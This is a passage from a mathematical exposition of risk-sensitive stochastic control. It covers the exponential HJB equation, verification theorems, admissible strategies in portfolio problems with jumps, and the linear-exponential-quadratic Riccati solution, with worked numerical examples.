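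When θ is negative, the infimum in the definition of ψ becomes a supremum, and holding the control at a constant v can only lower ψ. All the inequalities reverse, which gives

ψ_t + sup_u{Lᵘψ + θℓψ} = 0.

For negative θ, the substitution is still ψ = exp(θV), but the factor θψ is negative. Moving a negative factor outside a supremum turns the supremum into an infimum, so V satisfies the same equation as for positive θ, except that the coefficient θ/2 is negative and the new term rewards variability instead of penalising it.

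### The extra term as a price on variance

By Itô's formula, the random part of the change in V(t,X) is ∇V·σ dW. Over a short time h, its variance is about |σᵀ∇V|²h, so V(t,X) accumulates variance at the rate |σᵀ∇V|². The risk penalty in the equation is θ/2 times this rate.

The mean-variance approximation has the same factor of θ/2, but it can be poor when the possible outcomes are far apart. Over a short time h, V(X) moves only by order √h, and the higher cumulants contribute terms of order h² or smaller. These terms vanish when we divide by h and let h go to zero, so the mean-variance formula becomes exact in the limit. The running cost also fluctuates during the interval, but only by order h^(3/2), which is too small to affect the limit.

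Jia (2024), in *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty*, derives the term by expanding the certainty equivalent over a short interval, which works for either sign of θ. Jia credits Skiadas (2003) with observing that a risk-sensitive problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with a penalty on the variability of V(X). However, the penalty depends on V, which the controller is trying to find.

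This penalty does not cause the waste seen in the coin-toss example, which penalized the variance of the total cost. V is the lowest certainty equivalent attainable from each state, so the controller cannot shrink the differences between states by planning to waste money in the good ones.

The variance rate also makes sense when V is not smooth. Fix any control, and let Y(s) be the certainty equivalent at time s of the cost still to come. Then exp(θ(cost so far + Y(s))) is the conditional expectation of exp(θC), and is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected future change is always zero. If Brownian motion is the only source of randomness, a standard theorem allows one to write this martingale as an integral against dW. Taking the logarithm with Itô's formula gives

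dY = −(ℓ + (θ/2)|Z|²) ds + Z·dW, with Y(T) = g(X(T)),

for some process Z. This is a backward stochastic differential equation, so called because it specifies the final value instead of the initial one. Under an optimal control and with a smooth V, Z is σᵀ∇V, but Z exists even when V has no gradient. Dong and Shi work with this form of the problem, which they attribute to El Karoui and Hamadène.

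If the dW term has mean zero, integrating the equation and taking expectations gives

Y(t) = E[remaining cost] + (θ/2) E[∫ₜᵀ |Z|² ds].

The risk premium is therefore exactly θ/2 times the expected accumulated variance of Y. For the cart with its motor off and θ = 0.5, starting on the target, the certainty equivalent is 0.693 and the expected cost is 0.5, so the premium is 0.193. The accumulated variance of Y is 0.773. The variance of the cost itself is only 0.5, and using it instead would give a premium of 0.125. A shock moves Y more than it moves the expected cost because it also changes the premium for later shocks. The local variance term therefore also accounts for skewness and the higher cumulants.

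### The candidate policy

Once V is known, the equation suggests a feedback policy: at each (t,x), choose the u that minimises

LᵘV + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|².

This is only a candidate. A minimiser may not exist if, for example, the set of permitted controls is unbounded. Even if one exists at every point, we must prove separately that following it achieves V.

If the control affects only the drift, the variance term is the same for every u and can move outside the infimum. The controller then minimises b·∇V + ℓ, as in the risk-neutral problem, and θ affects the policy only through V. Van den Broek and colleagues consider

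dX = b(t,X) dt + B(t,X)(u dt + σ₀ dW), with running cost ½|Ru|² + q(t,x),

where B, R and σ₀ are matrices and RᵀR is invertible. The minimiser is u = −(RᵀR)⁻¹Bᵀ∇V, a formula in which θ does not appear. For the cart it is u = −V_x, exactly as before, but V now solves

V_t − ½(1 − θσ²)V_x² + ½σ²V_xx = 0.

In the ordinary equation, the term −½V_x² represents the benefit of steering. The variance penalty is also proportional to V_x² and offsets part of that benefit. When θσ² = 1, the two terms cancel and the equation becomes linear. This is a special case of a property that some numerical methods use.

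### When the control affects the noise

If σ depends on u, risk aversion enters the minimisation directly. The two terms that contain σ combine into

½ tr( σσᵀ(D²V + θ∇V∇Vᵀ) ).

In one dimension, noise of intensity σ therefore adds ½σ²(V_xx + θV_x²) to the cost per unit of time. For a risk-neutral controller (θ = 0), noise raises the cost where V is convex and lowers it where V is concave. For a risk-averse controller (θ > 0), noise lowers the cost only where V is concave enough that −V_xx > θV_x².

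Dong and Shi give an example in which the controller does nothing except switch noise on or off. The state follows dX = u dW with u equal to 0 or 1, the running cost is u² and the terminal cost is arctan x. The HJB equation is

V_t + inf_u u²{1 + ½V_xx + (θ/2)V_x²} = 0.

With V = arctan x, the expression in braces equals 1 + (θ/2 − x)/(1 + x²)². This is always positive for positive θ, so leaving the noise off is optimal, and V = arctan x solves the equation.

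Setting the cost of noise to zero removes the 1 and makes the effect of θ easier to see. Just before the deadline, V is still close to arctan x, so the expression has the same sign as θ/2 − x. A risk-neutral controller switches the noise on wherever x is positive, because arctan x is concave there and a step down lowers the cost more than an equal step up raises it. At θ = 2, the controller switches it on only where x is above 1.

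More commonly, noise is a side effect of acting. Suppose that pushing the cart also shakes it, so that the squared noise intensity is σ₀² + κ²u². Minimising over u gives

u = −V_x / (1 + κ²(V_xx + θV_x²)),

provided that the denominator is positive. For given values of V_x and V_xx, a more risk-averse controller pushes less hard, because pushing adds noise. The V_x² in the denominator also means that a quadratic V no longer solves the equation, which fits Lim and Zhou's remark about such problems.

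### Jumps

The derivation of the ψ equation used Brownian motion only through its generator. For any other Markov process with generator Lᵘ, substituting ψ = exp(θV) and dividing by θψ gives

V_t + inf_u{ℓ + (1/θ) exp(−θV) Lᵘexp(θV)} = 0.

The second term in braces is the nonlinear generator, which also appears in large deviations theory, the study of how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. *Large deviations for Markov processes with switching and homogenisation via Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2022) uses it with 1/ε in place of θ and lets ε go to zero.

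Suppose that the state sometimes jumps from x to x + z, and let ν(dz) be the rate of jumps of size z. The generator gains the term ∫(φ(x+z) − φ(x))ν(dz), and the V equation gains

(1/θ)∫( exp(θ[V(t,x+z) − V(t,x)]) − 1 )ν(dz).

As θ tends to zero, this becomes the expected rate at which jumps change V. For other values of θ, it depends on the whole distribution of the changes, not just their mean and variance. This is because a shorter time interval makes Brownian shocks smaller, but makes jumps less likely without changing their size.

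The difference can be large. Suppose that accidents occur at a rate of 0.1 per hour, that each one raises V by 50, and that θ = 0.05. The expected rise in V is 5 per hour. Adding θ/2 times the variance rate gives 11.25, while the exact term is 22.4.

Davis and Lleo derive the equation with this jump term for an investor whose returns depend on economic factors that can jump. They maximise a reward, so their value function is −V, and their integral contains a further term because they measure jumps relative to their average effect. Without that term, the integral involves differences of V but no derivatives. The integral still makes the equation nonlocal, because V at one point depends directly on V at every point a jump can reach from there.

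An earlier paper, Davis and Lleo (2009), in *Jump-Diffusion Risk-Sensitive Asset Management*, lets asset prices jump but not the factors. The equation then has no integral over V, because price jumps affect only the running cost. If an investor holds a fraction f of wealth in an asset whose price can fall by 40%, each such fall contributes

(1/θ)( (1 − 0.4f)^(−θ) − 1 )

multiplied by the rate at which falls occur. This is the same exponential formula as before. The investor's cost is minus the logarithm of wealth, and a fall raises it by −log(1 − 0.4f). With θ = 4 and half of the wealth in the asset, a fall raises the cost by 0.22, and the equation charges 0.36 for it. With all of the wealth in the asset, it raises the cost by 0.51 and the charge is 1.68. The charge tends to infinity as the possible loss approaches the whole of the investor's wealth.

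### Markov chains

In a continuous-time Markov chain, the state takes values in a countable set and moves from i to j at a rate λᵢⱼ(u), so every change is a jump. The integral becomes a sum:

V_t(t,i) + inf_u{ ℓ(t,i,u) + (1/θ) Σ λᵢⱼ(u)( exp(θ[V(t,j) − V(t,i)]) − 1 ) } = 0,

with the sum over all j other than i, and V(T,i) = g(i). Ghosh and Saha derive the corresponding ψ equation. It contains no derivatives in the state, so the only smoothness in question is in time. When the rates and costs are bounded and continuous in the control, they prove that the equation has exactly one bounded solution with a continuous time derivative. The derivation is then no longer formal, because the derivative it needs is part of the conclusion.

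Guo, Liu and Zhang (2018), in *Finite horizon risk-sensitive continuous-time Markov decision processes*, allow unbounded rates and costs. Their example is a queue in which every job has its own server. Jobs arrive at a fixed rate, and the controller chooses a common service rate a within fixed limits. With i jobs present, the running cost is ci + a for some constant c. They set θ = 1. For general θ, let D = V(t,i) − V(t,i−1) be the saving from having one job fewer. The terms in the V equation that contain a are

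a − ai(1 − exp(−θD))/θ.

This is linear in a, so the controller should work at the highest permitted rate when i(1 − exp(−θD))/θ exceeds 1, and at the lowest when it is below 1.

The formula gives more weight to a jump that raises V than to one that lowers it by the same amount. At θ = 0.05, an arrival that raises V by 20 counts as a cost of 34.4 times its rate, while a job completion that lowers V by 20 counts as a benefit of only 12.6 times its rate. The benefit per unit of rate can never exceed 1/θ, which is 20 here, however much a completion lowers V.

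Costs in this queue grow without limit as jobs accumulate, so Guo and colleagues cannot look for a bounded ψ. Instead, they restrict how fast ψ may grow with the number of jobs. They also write the equation in a form integrated over time, so the solution needs to be differentiable in time only almost everywhere.

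## The verification theorem: from a solution of the equation to an optimal policy

The derivation of the risk-sensitive HJB equation assumed that V is smooth and that an optimal policy exists. A verification theorem instead starts with a smooth solution of the equation and shows that this solution gives the value function and that the minimiser in the equation is an optimal policy. The solution can be found by any method, including a guess, like the quadratic for the cart. Pham notes that this classical approach suits problems where one can find a smooth solution or at least prove that one exists. Its first and most famous use in finance was Merton's portfolio problem.

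Under the exponential criterion, the calculation is short, but it exchanges a limit with an expectation, and this exchange can fail. In some ordinary problems, the conclusion is false unless we restrict the permitted controls.

### Statement of the theorem

Take θ > 0. Write φ for a solution of the exponential equation and keep ψ for the exponential value function, since we do not yet know that they are equal. For a control u that starts from state x at time t, let

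M(s) = exp(θ∫ₜˢ ℓ(r,X(r),u(r)) dr) φ(s,X(s)).

A stopping time is a random time that an observer can recognise when it arrives, without seeing the future. The first moment at which the cart is at distance 2 is an example. Suppose that:

1. φ is positive and continuous up to time T. Before T it has a continuous first derivative in t and continuous second derivatives in x. It satisfies φ_t + inf_u{Lᵘφ + θℓφ} = 0, with φ(T,x) = exp(θg(x)).
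2. A measurable function π(t,x) attains the infimum at every (t,x).
3. Under u = π(t,X), the state equation has a solution up to time T from every starting point, and the resulting control is admissible.
4. For every admissible control with a finite certainty equivalent, the values of M at all stopping times up to T form a uniformly integrable family (defined below).

Then φ = ψ, the value function is V = (1/θ) log φ, and π is an optimal policy.

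The second condition is mild, because measurability excludes only extremely irregular rules. The third is more restrictive. Suppose a cart without noise moves right at speed 1 whenever x ≤ 0 and left at speed 1 whenever x > 0. No path starting from 0 obeys this rule. The cart cannot leave 0 in either direction, because the motion on both sides is back towards 0, and it cannot stay there, because the rule requires it to move right at speed 1. Minimisers often jump in this way when the cost is linear in the control.

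### Local martingales and uniform integrability

Let A(s) be the exponential factor in M. Itô's formula and the product rule give, as before,

dM = A(φ_t + Lᵘφ + θℓφ) ds + A∇φ·σ dW.

By the equation for φ, the bracket is never negative, and it is zero under π. If the dW term has mean zero, which we have not yet shown, then M has a constant mean under π and a non-decreasing mean under every other control, and the proof is complete.

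The dW term has mean zero if we stop at τₙ, the first time at which |X| or the accumulated square of the coefficient A∇φ·σ reaches n, or at T − 1/n if that comes sooner. As n grows, τₙ tends to T. A process that becomes a martingale when stopped along such a sequence is called a local martingale. M is a local martingale under π. Under any other control it is a local submartingale, meaning that the means of its stopped versions never fall.

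A local martingale need not have a constant mean. For example, let dX = X² dW with X(0) = 1. X has no drift and stays positive, yet the mean of X(1) is only 0.683, because the noise grows so fast with X that very rare paths climb enormously and then come back down. If we stop X when it reaches 1,000, the mean at time 1 is exactly 1. Only about 3 paths in 10,000 reach that level, but they contribute 0.317 to the mean. If we stop at a million instead, about 3 paths in ten million get there, and they still contribute 0.317, which is the amount missing from the mean when we don't stop X.

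This example also shows that the first three conditions are not enough. Suppose there is no control or running cost, with T = 1, θ = 1 and g(x) = log x for x > 0. The equation is φ_t + ½x⁴φ_xx = 0 with φ(T,x) = x, and φ = x solves it. At x = 1 this solution gives a certainty equivalent of log 1 = 0, but the correct value is log 0.683 = −0.38.

Uniform integrability rules this out. A family of random variables is uniformly integrable if the part of the mean that comes from values above K tends to zero as K grows, at a rate that holds for the whole family. If the variables M(τₙ) are uniformly integrable and converge to M(T), their means converge to the mean of M(T). In the example, values of 1,000 or more account for at least 0.317 of the mean at some stopping time, and so do values of a million or more.

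### The proof

Under π, the stopped process has a constant mean, so φ(t,x) = E[M(τₙ)] for every n. As n grows, M(τₙ) tends to M(T), which equals exp(θC) because of the terminal condition. Fatou's lemma states that for non-negative random variables the mean of the limit is at most the limit of the means. (Part of the mean can disappear in the limit, as with X above, but nothing can appear.) Therefore

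E[exp(θC)] ≤ φ(t,x) under π.

So the policy's cost is at most the certainty equivalent (1/θ) log φ, and this half of the proof did not use uniform integrability. *Utility maximization in constrained and unbounded financial markets* (2017) likewise uses the fact that, for an investor with exponential utility, the relevant process under the candidate strategy is a positive local martingale and hence a supermartingale, a process whose mean never rises.

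Under any other control, the same stopping argument gives φ(t,x) ≤ E[M(τₙ)]. Fatou's lemma is no help here, because it allows E[exp(θC)] to be smaller than the limit of these means, and we need to show that it is not. Uniform integrability makes the two equal, so

φ(t,x) ≤ E[exp(θC)] for every admissible control.

If the control has an infinite certainty equivalent, this holds trivially. Since π is admissible, both inequalities apply to it, so its expected exponential cost is exactly φ(t,x), and no admissible control does better. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives the statement for V.

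The theorem also implies uniqueness. Once the class of controls is fixed, any two solutions that satisfy the conditions both equal ψ.

For negative θ, the controller maximizes E[exp(θC)], so M is a local supermartingale under every control. Fatou's lemma now gives E[exp(θC)] ≤ φ(t,x) for every control, without restriction. Uniform integrability is needed only for M under the candidate policy, to show that the policy attains the bound.

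Hu, Imkeller and Müller (2005), in *Utility maximization in incomplete markets*, treat a problem of each kind. One investor maximises the mean of a power of final wealth, E[X(T)^q] with 0 < q < 1, which is the exponential criterion with cost −log X(T) and θ = −q. For this investor they place hardly any restriction on the strategies and use Fatou's lemma for the general bound. For the investor with exponential utility over wealth itself, which corresponds to positive θ, they require uniform integrability in the definition of an admissible strategy.

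### Why the exponential makes this harder

In the risk-neutral problem, the accumulated cost plus V(s,X(s)) plays the role of M. If the coefficients grow at most linearly and the controls satisfy suitable moment bounds, the largest value of |X| before T has finite moments of every order. If V and ℓ also grow no faster than some power of |x|, a single random variable with finite mean bounds the process at every stopping time. These conditions hold in most applications.

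With the exponential criterion, M contains exp(θV(X)), and finite moments of X do not guarantee that this term has a finite expectation. If X behaves like Brownian motion, linear growth of V in |x| is safe but quadratic growth may not be, as in the example of the cart with its motor off. When the noise is proportional to X, as in common models of prices, X is lognormal and even linear growth is too fast.

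One standard test for uniform integrability, due to de La Vallée Poussin, is that E[M(τ)^p] stays below a fixed bound for some p > 1 and all stopping times τ. *Utility maximization with current utility on the wealth* (2013) uses this test in an ordinary expected-utility problem. In the exponential problem, M^p is the same kind of exponential with risk parameter pθ. The test therefore requires the expectation to stay bounded even at a slightly higher level of risk aversion.

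Guo and colleagues obtain this margin with weight functions. In their queue, costs grow linearly with the number of jobs i, and they use a weight of the form exp(di), with d large enough for the weight to far exceed the exponential of the cost rate. The expected weight grows at most exponentially in time, because new jobs arrive at a fixed rate and the number of arrivals has finite exponential moments of every order. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so it also needs a similar bound for the fourth power of the weight. These bounds are crude, but the proof only requires them to be finite.

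No further restriction on the controls is needed when ℓ is non-negative and both φ and g are bounded. In that case M never exceeds a constant times exp(θ∫ℓ), with the integral taken up to T. If this variable has a finite mean, M is uniformly integrable. If its mean is infinite, the control's certainty equivalent is infinite too, and there is nothing to prove.

Unbounded controls cause trouble even without an exponential criterion. In the portfolio problem of *Smooth Value Functions for a Class of Nonsmooth Utility Maximization Problems* (2010), the set of strategies is unbounded and wealth may not have a finite second moment, so the usual stopping argument is unavailable. The paper therefore admits only strategies that satisfy a stronger integrability condition than usual.

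### An investor with exponential utility

Suppose an investor can hold a stock or cash that pays no interest. With u dollars in the stock, wealth X follows

dX = u(μ dt + σ dW),

where μ is the expected return and σ is the volatility. The investor wants a high certainty equivalent of final wealth, so the cost is C = −X(T). There is no running cost. (Writers on finance usually write γ for the risk parameter θ in this problem.)

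Translation invariance suggests trying V(t,x) = −x − a(T − t) for some constant a. Then V_x = −1 and V_xx = 0, and the equation becomes

a + inf_u{−μu + (θ/2)σ²u²} = 0.

The minimiser is u* = μ/(θσ²), which gives a = μ²/(2θσ²). The certainty equivalent of final wealth is therefore

x + μ²(T − t)/(2θσ²).

For example, let μ = 0.06, σ = 0.2 and θ = 0.00001 per dollar. An investor with this θ would pay about 500 dollars to avoid an even bet of 10,000 dollars. The optimal holding is 150,000 dollars, which earns 9,000 dollars a year on average with a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars. The risk premium is θ/2 times the variance, or 4,500 dollars, so the certainty equivalent of the gain is 4,500 dollars a year.

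Neither the holding nor the gain depends on wealth. Under the optimal policy, someone with 10,000 dollars borrows 140,000 to buy 150,000 dollars' worth of stock, and someone with ten million buys the same amount.

In exponential form the solution is φ(t,x) = exp(−θx − μ²(T − t)/(2σ²)). For a general strategy, completing the square gives

dM = ½θ²σ²(u − u*)²M ds − θσuM dW.

The ds term is positive whenever the investor departs from u*, and its coefficient is proportional to the square of the departure. Some strategies still have a much higher certainty equivalent than holding 150,000 dollars, so this argument is not a complete proof that 150,000 dollars is the best holding.

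### Doubling strategies

A gambler who bets 1 on a fair coin and doubles the bet after each loss until the first win will end up 1 ahead with probability one. But a run of n losses leaves a debt of 2ⁿ − 1, and no casino allows an unlimited number of such bets, whereas a continuous-time model allows infinitely many in a single year.

The investor can achieve the same thing by holding

u(s) = c/(σ√(T − s))

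dollars of stock at time s, and selling everything as soon as the total gain reaches a target K. The accumulated variance of the gain by time s is c² log(T/(T − s)), which tends to infinity as s approaches T. The gain therefore behaves like a Brownian motion that has unlimited time to run, with some help from the stock's positive drift, and it reaches K before T with probability one. With T = 1 and c = 100,000, the investor starts with 500,000 dollars of stock. If the gain is still below K an hour before the end of the year, the holding is by then about 47 million dollars.

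Final wealth is exactly x + K. If K is $1,000,000, the certainty equivalent of the gain is also $1,000,000, compared with $4,500 for the supposedly optimal policy. Since K is arbitrary, no best strategy exists.

The theorem does not apply, because the fourth condition fails. On the way to a million-dollar gain, the loss first reaches a billion dollars with a probability of up to 1 in 1,001, and the factor exp(−θX) in M is then about exp(10,000) times its starting value. If we stop the process when it hits either the target or a large loss, the mean of M is enormous, consistent with the positive ds term. But by time T all those losses have been recovered, and M(T) is below its starting value on every path. As with the process dX = X² dW, the mean comes from ever rarer and more extreme paths, whose contribution vanishes in the limit.

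### Which strategies to admit

Biagini and Černý (2009), in *Admissible Strategies in Semimartingale Portfolio Selection*, credit Harrison and Kreps (1979) with pointing out that unrestricted trading allows arbitrage even in the standard Black-Scholes model. They blame the mathematical theory of integration, which permits far more strategies than make sense in finance, rather than the price model. According to *Convex duality and Orlicz spaces in expected utility maximization* (2017), Merton's pioneering work had implicitly used unrestricted integration. The usual remedy is to admit only "tame" strategies, whose wealth never falls below some constant. This constant acts like a credit limit and may differ between strategies.

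For a tame strategy, exp(−θX) is bounded, so the lower bound in the verification theorem holds and no such strategy can gain more than 4,500 dollars a year. But the optimal policy, a constant holding of 150,000 dollars, is not tame, because it makes wealth a Brownian motion with drift, which can fall below any level. Requiring strategies to be tame therefore excludes the optimal policy as well as the doubling strategies.

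In this example the practical loss is small. Suppose that the investor holds 150,000 dollars of stock for a year but sells everything if losses reach a fixed limit:

| Loss limit | Certainty equivalent of the gain |
|---|---|
| 30,000 dollars | about 3,800 dollars |
| 60,000 dollars | about 4,450 dollars |
| 90,000 dollars | about 4,498 dollars |
| None | 4,500 dollars |

Tame strategies can get arbitrarily close to 4,500 but never reach it. The value function is therefore correct, although no tame strategy is optimal.

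Hu and colleagues instead admit a strategy if it is square integrable and the variables exp(−θX(τ)), for all stopping times τ, are uniformly integrable. The uniform integrability requirement is the fourth condition of the theorem, except that it involves only wealth and not φ, so we can say which strategies are permitted before solving the problem. This definition excludes doubling strategies but admits the constant holding.

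Their setting is also more general. The return and volatility may depend on the whole past, so there may be no HJB equation in a finite number of variables, and they use a backward stochastic differential equation instead. The investor may have a bounded liability at time T, and holdings must lie in a closed set that need not be convex. The best policy is a permitted holding closest to the unconstrained one, with distance measured in units of risk. In the example above, if a broker limits the holding to 100,000 dollars, the best holding is exactly that amount, and the gain falls to 4,000 dollars a year. If the stock is only available in blocks of 100,000 dollars, one block and two blocks are equally good, since both are 50,000 dollars from the ideal. The verification argument still holds, although the optimal policy is then not unique.

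Biagini and Černý give another definition, which covers many utility functions. They begin with simple strategies that trade on finitely many dates and, in the standard case, keep wealth bounded. A general strategy is admissible if simple ones approximate both its wealth at every date and its expected utility. A doubling strategy fails the second requirement, because simple strategies with bounded wealth cannot gain more than 4,500 dollars a year in certainty equivalent, so their expected utility cannot approach that of a sure million. Under mild conditions the optimal strategy is admissible. I find this definition the most natural, because it excludes only strategies whose apparent performance no real sequence of trades could approach.

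Hernández-Hernández, in *On the relation between risk sensitive control and indifference pricing*, restricts the holdings directly by requiring that exp(ε|u|) have a bounded mean for some ε > 0. The investor faces random volatility and may own an option. The optimal holding is μ/(θσ²) plus corrections that hedge the option and the changes in volatility. For example, if the option gains 50 cents for every dollar that the stock gains, the investor holds half a share less. The proof takes the limit along the stopping times in a single sentence, and the theorem does not require the solution to be bounded. A bounded solution and suitable stopping times would justify that step, because the running cost in this problem never changes sign.

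### Asset management with jumps

Fund managers usually measure performance by percentage growth, so a fixed dollar holding suits them poorly. If the cost C is minus the logarithm of final wealth W, then E[exp(θC)] = E[W^(−θ)], and the optimal policy sets fractions of wealth instead of dollar amounts.

Davis and Lleo (2010), in *Jump-Diffusion Risk-Sensitive Asset Management I*, credit Bielecki and Pliska with first making continuous-time risk-sensitive control practical for choosing portfolios. Bielecki and Pliska used this logarithmic criterion in a model where economic factors, such as interest rates, drive expected returns. They found the optimal policy and solved the HJB equation assuming that the noise in asset prices is uncorrelated with that in the factors. Davis and Lleo call this assumption unrealistic, and later work relaxed it.

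Kuroda and Nagai then contributed a change of measure that simplifies the problem. Log wealth contains a dW term, and its coefficient depends on the portfolio h. Without jumps, the exponential of the cost splits into two factors: exp(θ∫g ds), where g depends only on the economic factors and the portfolio, and

χ = exp(−θ∫hᵀΣ dW − ½θ²∫|Σᵀh|² ds),

where Σ is the volatility matrix of the assets. If χ(T) has mean 1, it can serve as a set of weights that defines a new probability law for the paths. Under the new law, wealth drops out of the state, g becomes an ordinary running cost, and the portfolio appears in the drift of the economic factors. With one stock and no factors, g = ½(1 + θ)σ²h² − μh, so the best fraction is μ/((1 + θ)σ²). For μ = 0.06, σ = 0.2 and θ = 4, that is 30% of wealth.

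Davis and Lleo extend the method to assets whose prices can jump. In the one-stock example, adding a 40% crash that occurs once in twenty years on average reduces the best fraction from 30% to about 16%.

The process χ is a local martingale, so its mean can be less than 1, in which case it does not define a probability law. Davis and Lleo therefore define a strategy as admissible only if χ has mean 1. This condition is easy to check with standard tests in models without jumps. Fewer tests are available when there are jumps, and Davis and Lleo need a separate argument to show that their optimal strategy is admissible.

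In another respect, jumps make verification easier, because they force the portfolio to be bounded. Wealth must stay positive after any possible jump, so if a stock can suddenly fall by 40% or rise by 50%, the fraction h must lie between −2 and 2.5. With h bounded, g grows at most linearly in the factors. Without jumps, the best portfolio is typically linear in the factors and g is quadratic, so exponential moments can become infinite.

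Davis and Lleo prove the theorem for the exponential problem first, in two parts. In the first part, φ is a bounded smooth function that satisfies the equation with "≥ 0" in place of "= 0" and does not exceed the terminal value at time T. They stop the factor process once it has moved a distance N, apply Itô's formula, and let N grow. Because φ is bounded and g grows at most linearly, the stopped quantities are all bounded by a constant times the exponential of a multiple of the largest |X|, which has a finite mean. So φ is a lower bound on the exponential cost of every strategy. This is useful even without an exact solution, because if a simple strategy's exponential cost is only slightly above such a bound, there is little point in looking for a better strategy.

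The second part assumes that φ satisfies the equation with equality and that the minimiser gives an admissible strategy. The inequalities then become equalities, so φ is the exponential value function and the strategy is optimal.

The result for the logarithm follows as a corollary, since an increasing function of the criterion has the same best strategy. Working in this order avoids an unnecessary restriction. The certainty equivalent of log wealth can rise without limit as the factors forecast higher returns, but the exponential cost then simply approaches zero and stays bounded. (The corollary as printed asks for a bounded logarithm, which the argument does not need, and repeats the terminal value of the exponential problem where it should have the logarithm of initial wealth.)

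### What the theorem assumes

The conditions are sufficient for optimality, and the hardest to meet is that a solution exists. If nobody can find a smooth φ, the theorem gives no information about whether an optimal policy exists. In a 2010 talk on the model with jumps in both prices and factors, Davis and Lleo called the existence of a smooth solution "the most difficult and intricate step". For the model with jumps in prices only, they prove existence separately, by repeatedly improving a policy and solving a linear equation each time.

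Verification does not require all of this smoothness. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Measurable Coefficients and Applications* (2025) proves verification theorems for the ordinary expected-cost criterion using solutions that have second derivatives only almost everywhere. The equation may then fail on a set of states with zero volume. The proof still works when the noise acts in every direction, because the expected time the state spends in such a set is zero and a version of Itô's formula still holds. If the noise is absent in some direction, the state can stay on a kink, and the argument fails.

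The existence problem is much easier when one can guess the form of the solution. Lleo and Runggaldier (2026), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning*, study a manager who rebalances at fixed dates and tries to beat a benchmark. They replace Kuroda and Nagai's change of measure with a duality that turns the problem into a linear-quadratic game. The value function is then quadratic in the factors, and they compute its coefficients backwards from the final date. The main conditions to check are that no asset is redundant and that the eigenvalues of a certain matrix stay below 1.

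## Linear dynamics with quadratic costs: an explicit solution and where it breaks down

When the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, a quadratic V solves the risk-sensitive HJB equation, and finding it requires solving only ordinary differential equations. Jacobson solved this linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian (LEQG) problem in 1973 by exhibiting such a V. But the solution may not extend over the whole horizon. If θ or the horizon is too large, every policy has an infinite certainty equivalent.

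### The risk-sensitive Riccati equation

The state follows

dX = (AX + Bu) dt + F dW,

and the cost of a run is

C = ½∫₀ᵀ (XᵀQX + uᵀRu) dt + ½X(T)ᵀMX(T).

The matrices Q, R and M are symmetric, with Q and M positive semidefinite and R positive definite. There is no limit on the size of the control u.

Try V(t,x) = ½xᵀΠ(t)x + c(t), where Π is a symmetric matrix. Then ∇V = Πx and D²V = Π, so the HJB equation becomes

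½xᵀΠ′x + c′ + inf_u{(Ax + Bu)ᵀΠx + ½xᵀQx + ½uᵀRu} + ½ tr(FFᵀΠ) + (θ/2)|FᵀΠx|² = 0.

The minimiser is u = −R⁻¹BᵀΠx, and it contributes −½xᵀΠBR⁻¹BᵀΠx. The equation must hold for every x, so the quadratic terms have to cancel among themselves, and so do the constants:

−Π′ = AᵀΠ + ΠA + Q − Π(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − θFFᵀ)Π, with Π(T) = M,

−c′ = ½ tr(FFᵀΠ), with c(T) = 0.

The first line is a Riccati equation, a differential equation in which the unknown appears squared. Solving it backwards from T gives Π, and integrating then gives c. With ten state variables, Π has 55 distinct entries, so the computation is trivial, whereas a grid for the partial differential equation with 100 points in each direction would have 10²⁰ points.

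### Why the noise enters the policy

At θ = 0, the noise matrix F appears only in c, so it does not affect the policy. For positive θ, the equation also includes a variance penalty proportional to |FᵀΠx|², which grows with the distance from the target. V is steeper far from the target, so a shock of a given size changes the cost more there. The controller pushes harder toward the target to reduce this penalty.

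The cart from the first section has A = Q = 0, B = R = M = 1 and F = σ. Its Riccati equation has the solution Π = 1/(1 + (1 − θσ²)(T − t)), so the policy is

u = −x/(1 + (1 − θσ²)(T − t)).

With one unit of time left and θ = 1, the speed is 0.5 times the distance when the rail does not vibrate (σ = 0), 0.57 times when σ = 0.5, and 1 times when σ = 1. A risk-neutral controller uses 0.5 times the distance in all three cases.

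The table shows the effect of θ for σ = T = 1 and a cart that starts on the target:

| θ | Gain at the start and at the end | Mean cost | Variance of cost | Chance of ending more than 2 from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1 | 0.347 | 0.193 | 0.47% |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.358 | 0.169 | 0.24% |
| 1.5 | 2, 1 | 0.394 | 0.157 | 0.13% |

Going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 halves the chance of a large miss and raises the mean cost by only 3%. The next increase in θ roughly halves that chance again but raises the mean cost by another 10%. At θ = 2 the certainty equivalent becomes infinite. Van den Broek and colleagues describe the same pattern for problems of this type. The controller pushes harder as the deadline approaches when θσ² is below 1, and pushes hardest at the start when θσ² is above 1.

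The Stanford lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* show similar diminishing returns in a larger discrete-time example, a chain of linked states where the terminal cost depends only on the last state. Raising θ from 0 to 1.25 lowers the standard deviation of the cost by 8% and raises the mean by 5%. Raising it further to 2 lowers the standard deviation by only another 2% and raises the mean by 15%.

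An engineer who revises the noise estimate must also recompute the controller, because the gain depends on the noise. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, suggests that this has held back the use of risk-sensitive controllers, and proves a useful exception in discrete time. Some controllers add random noise to their commands as a watermark. If an attacker replays old sensor readings, they no longer match the watermark, which reveals the attack. This added noise disturbs the state but does not change the gain, provided that the cost is computed from the noisy command actually applied. The cost still to come is then a quadratic function of the applied command, centred on the best one, and adding symmetric noise to the command does not move the centre. The noise does raise the cost, and too much of it makes the certainty equivalent infinite.

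### A proof by completing the square

*A Direct Method for Solving Stochastic Control Problems* (Duncan and Pasik-Duncan, 2012) sketches a proof of optimality that does not use the HJB equation. *Linear-Exponential-Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Duncan, 2013) gives the full proof.

Suppose that the Riccati equation has a solution on the whole of [0,T]. Take any control u, and write u* = −R⁻¹BᵀΠX for the control that the candidate policy would choose in the same state. Apply Itô's formula to ½XᵀΠX, replace Π′ using the Riccati equation, and add the running cost. The terms in u combine into a square, which leaves

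C = V(0,x) + ½∫(u − u*)ᵀR(u − u*) dt + ∫XᵀΠF dW − (θ/2)∫|FᵀΠX|² dt,

with all integrals from 0 to T. Multiplying by θ and taking exponentials gives

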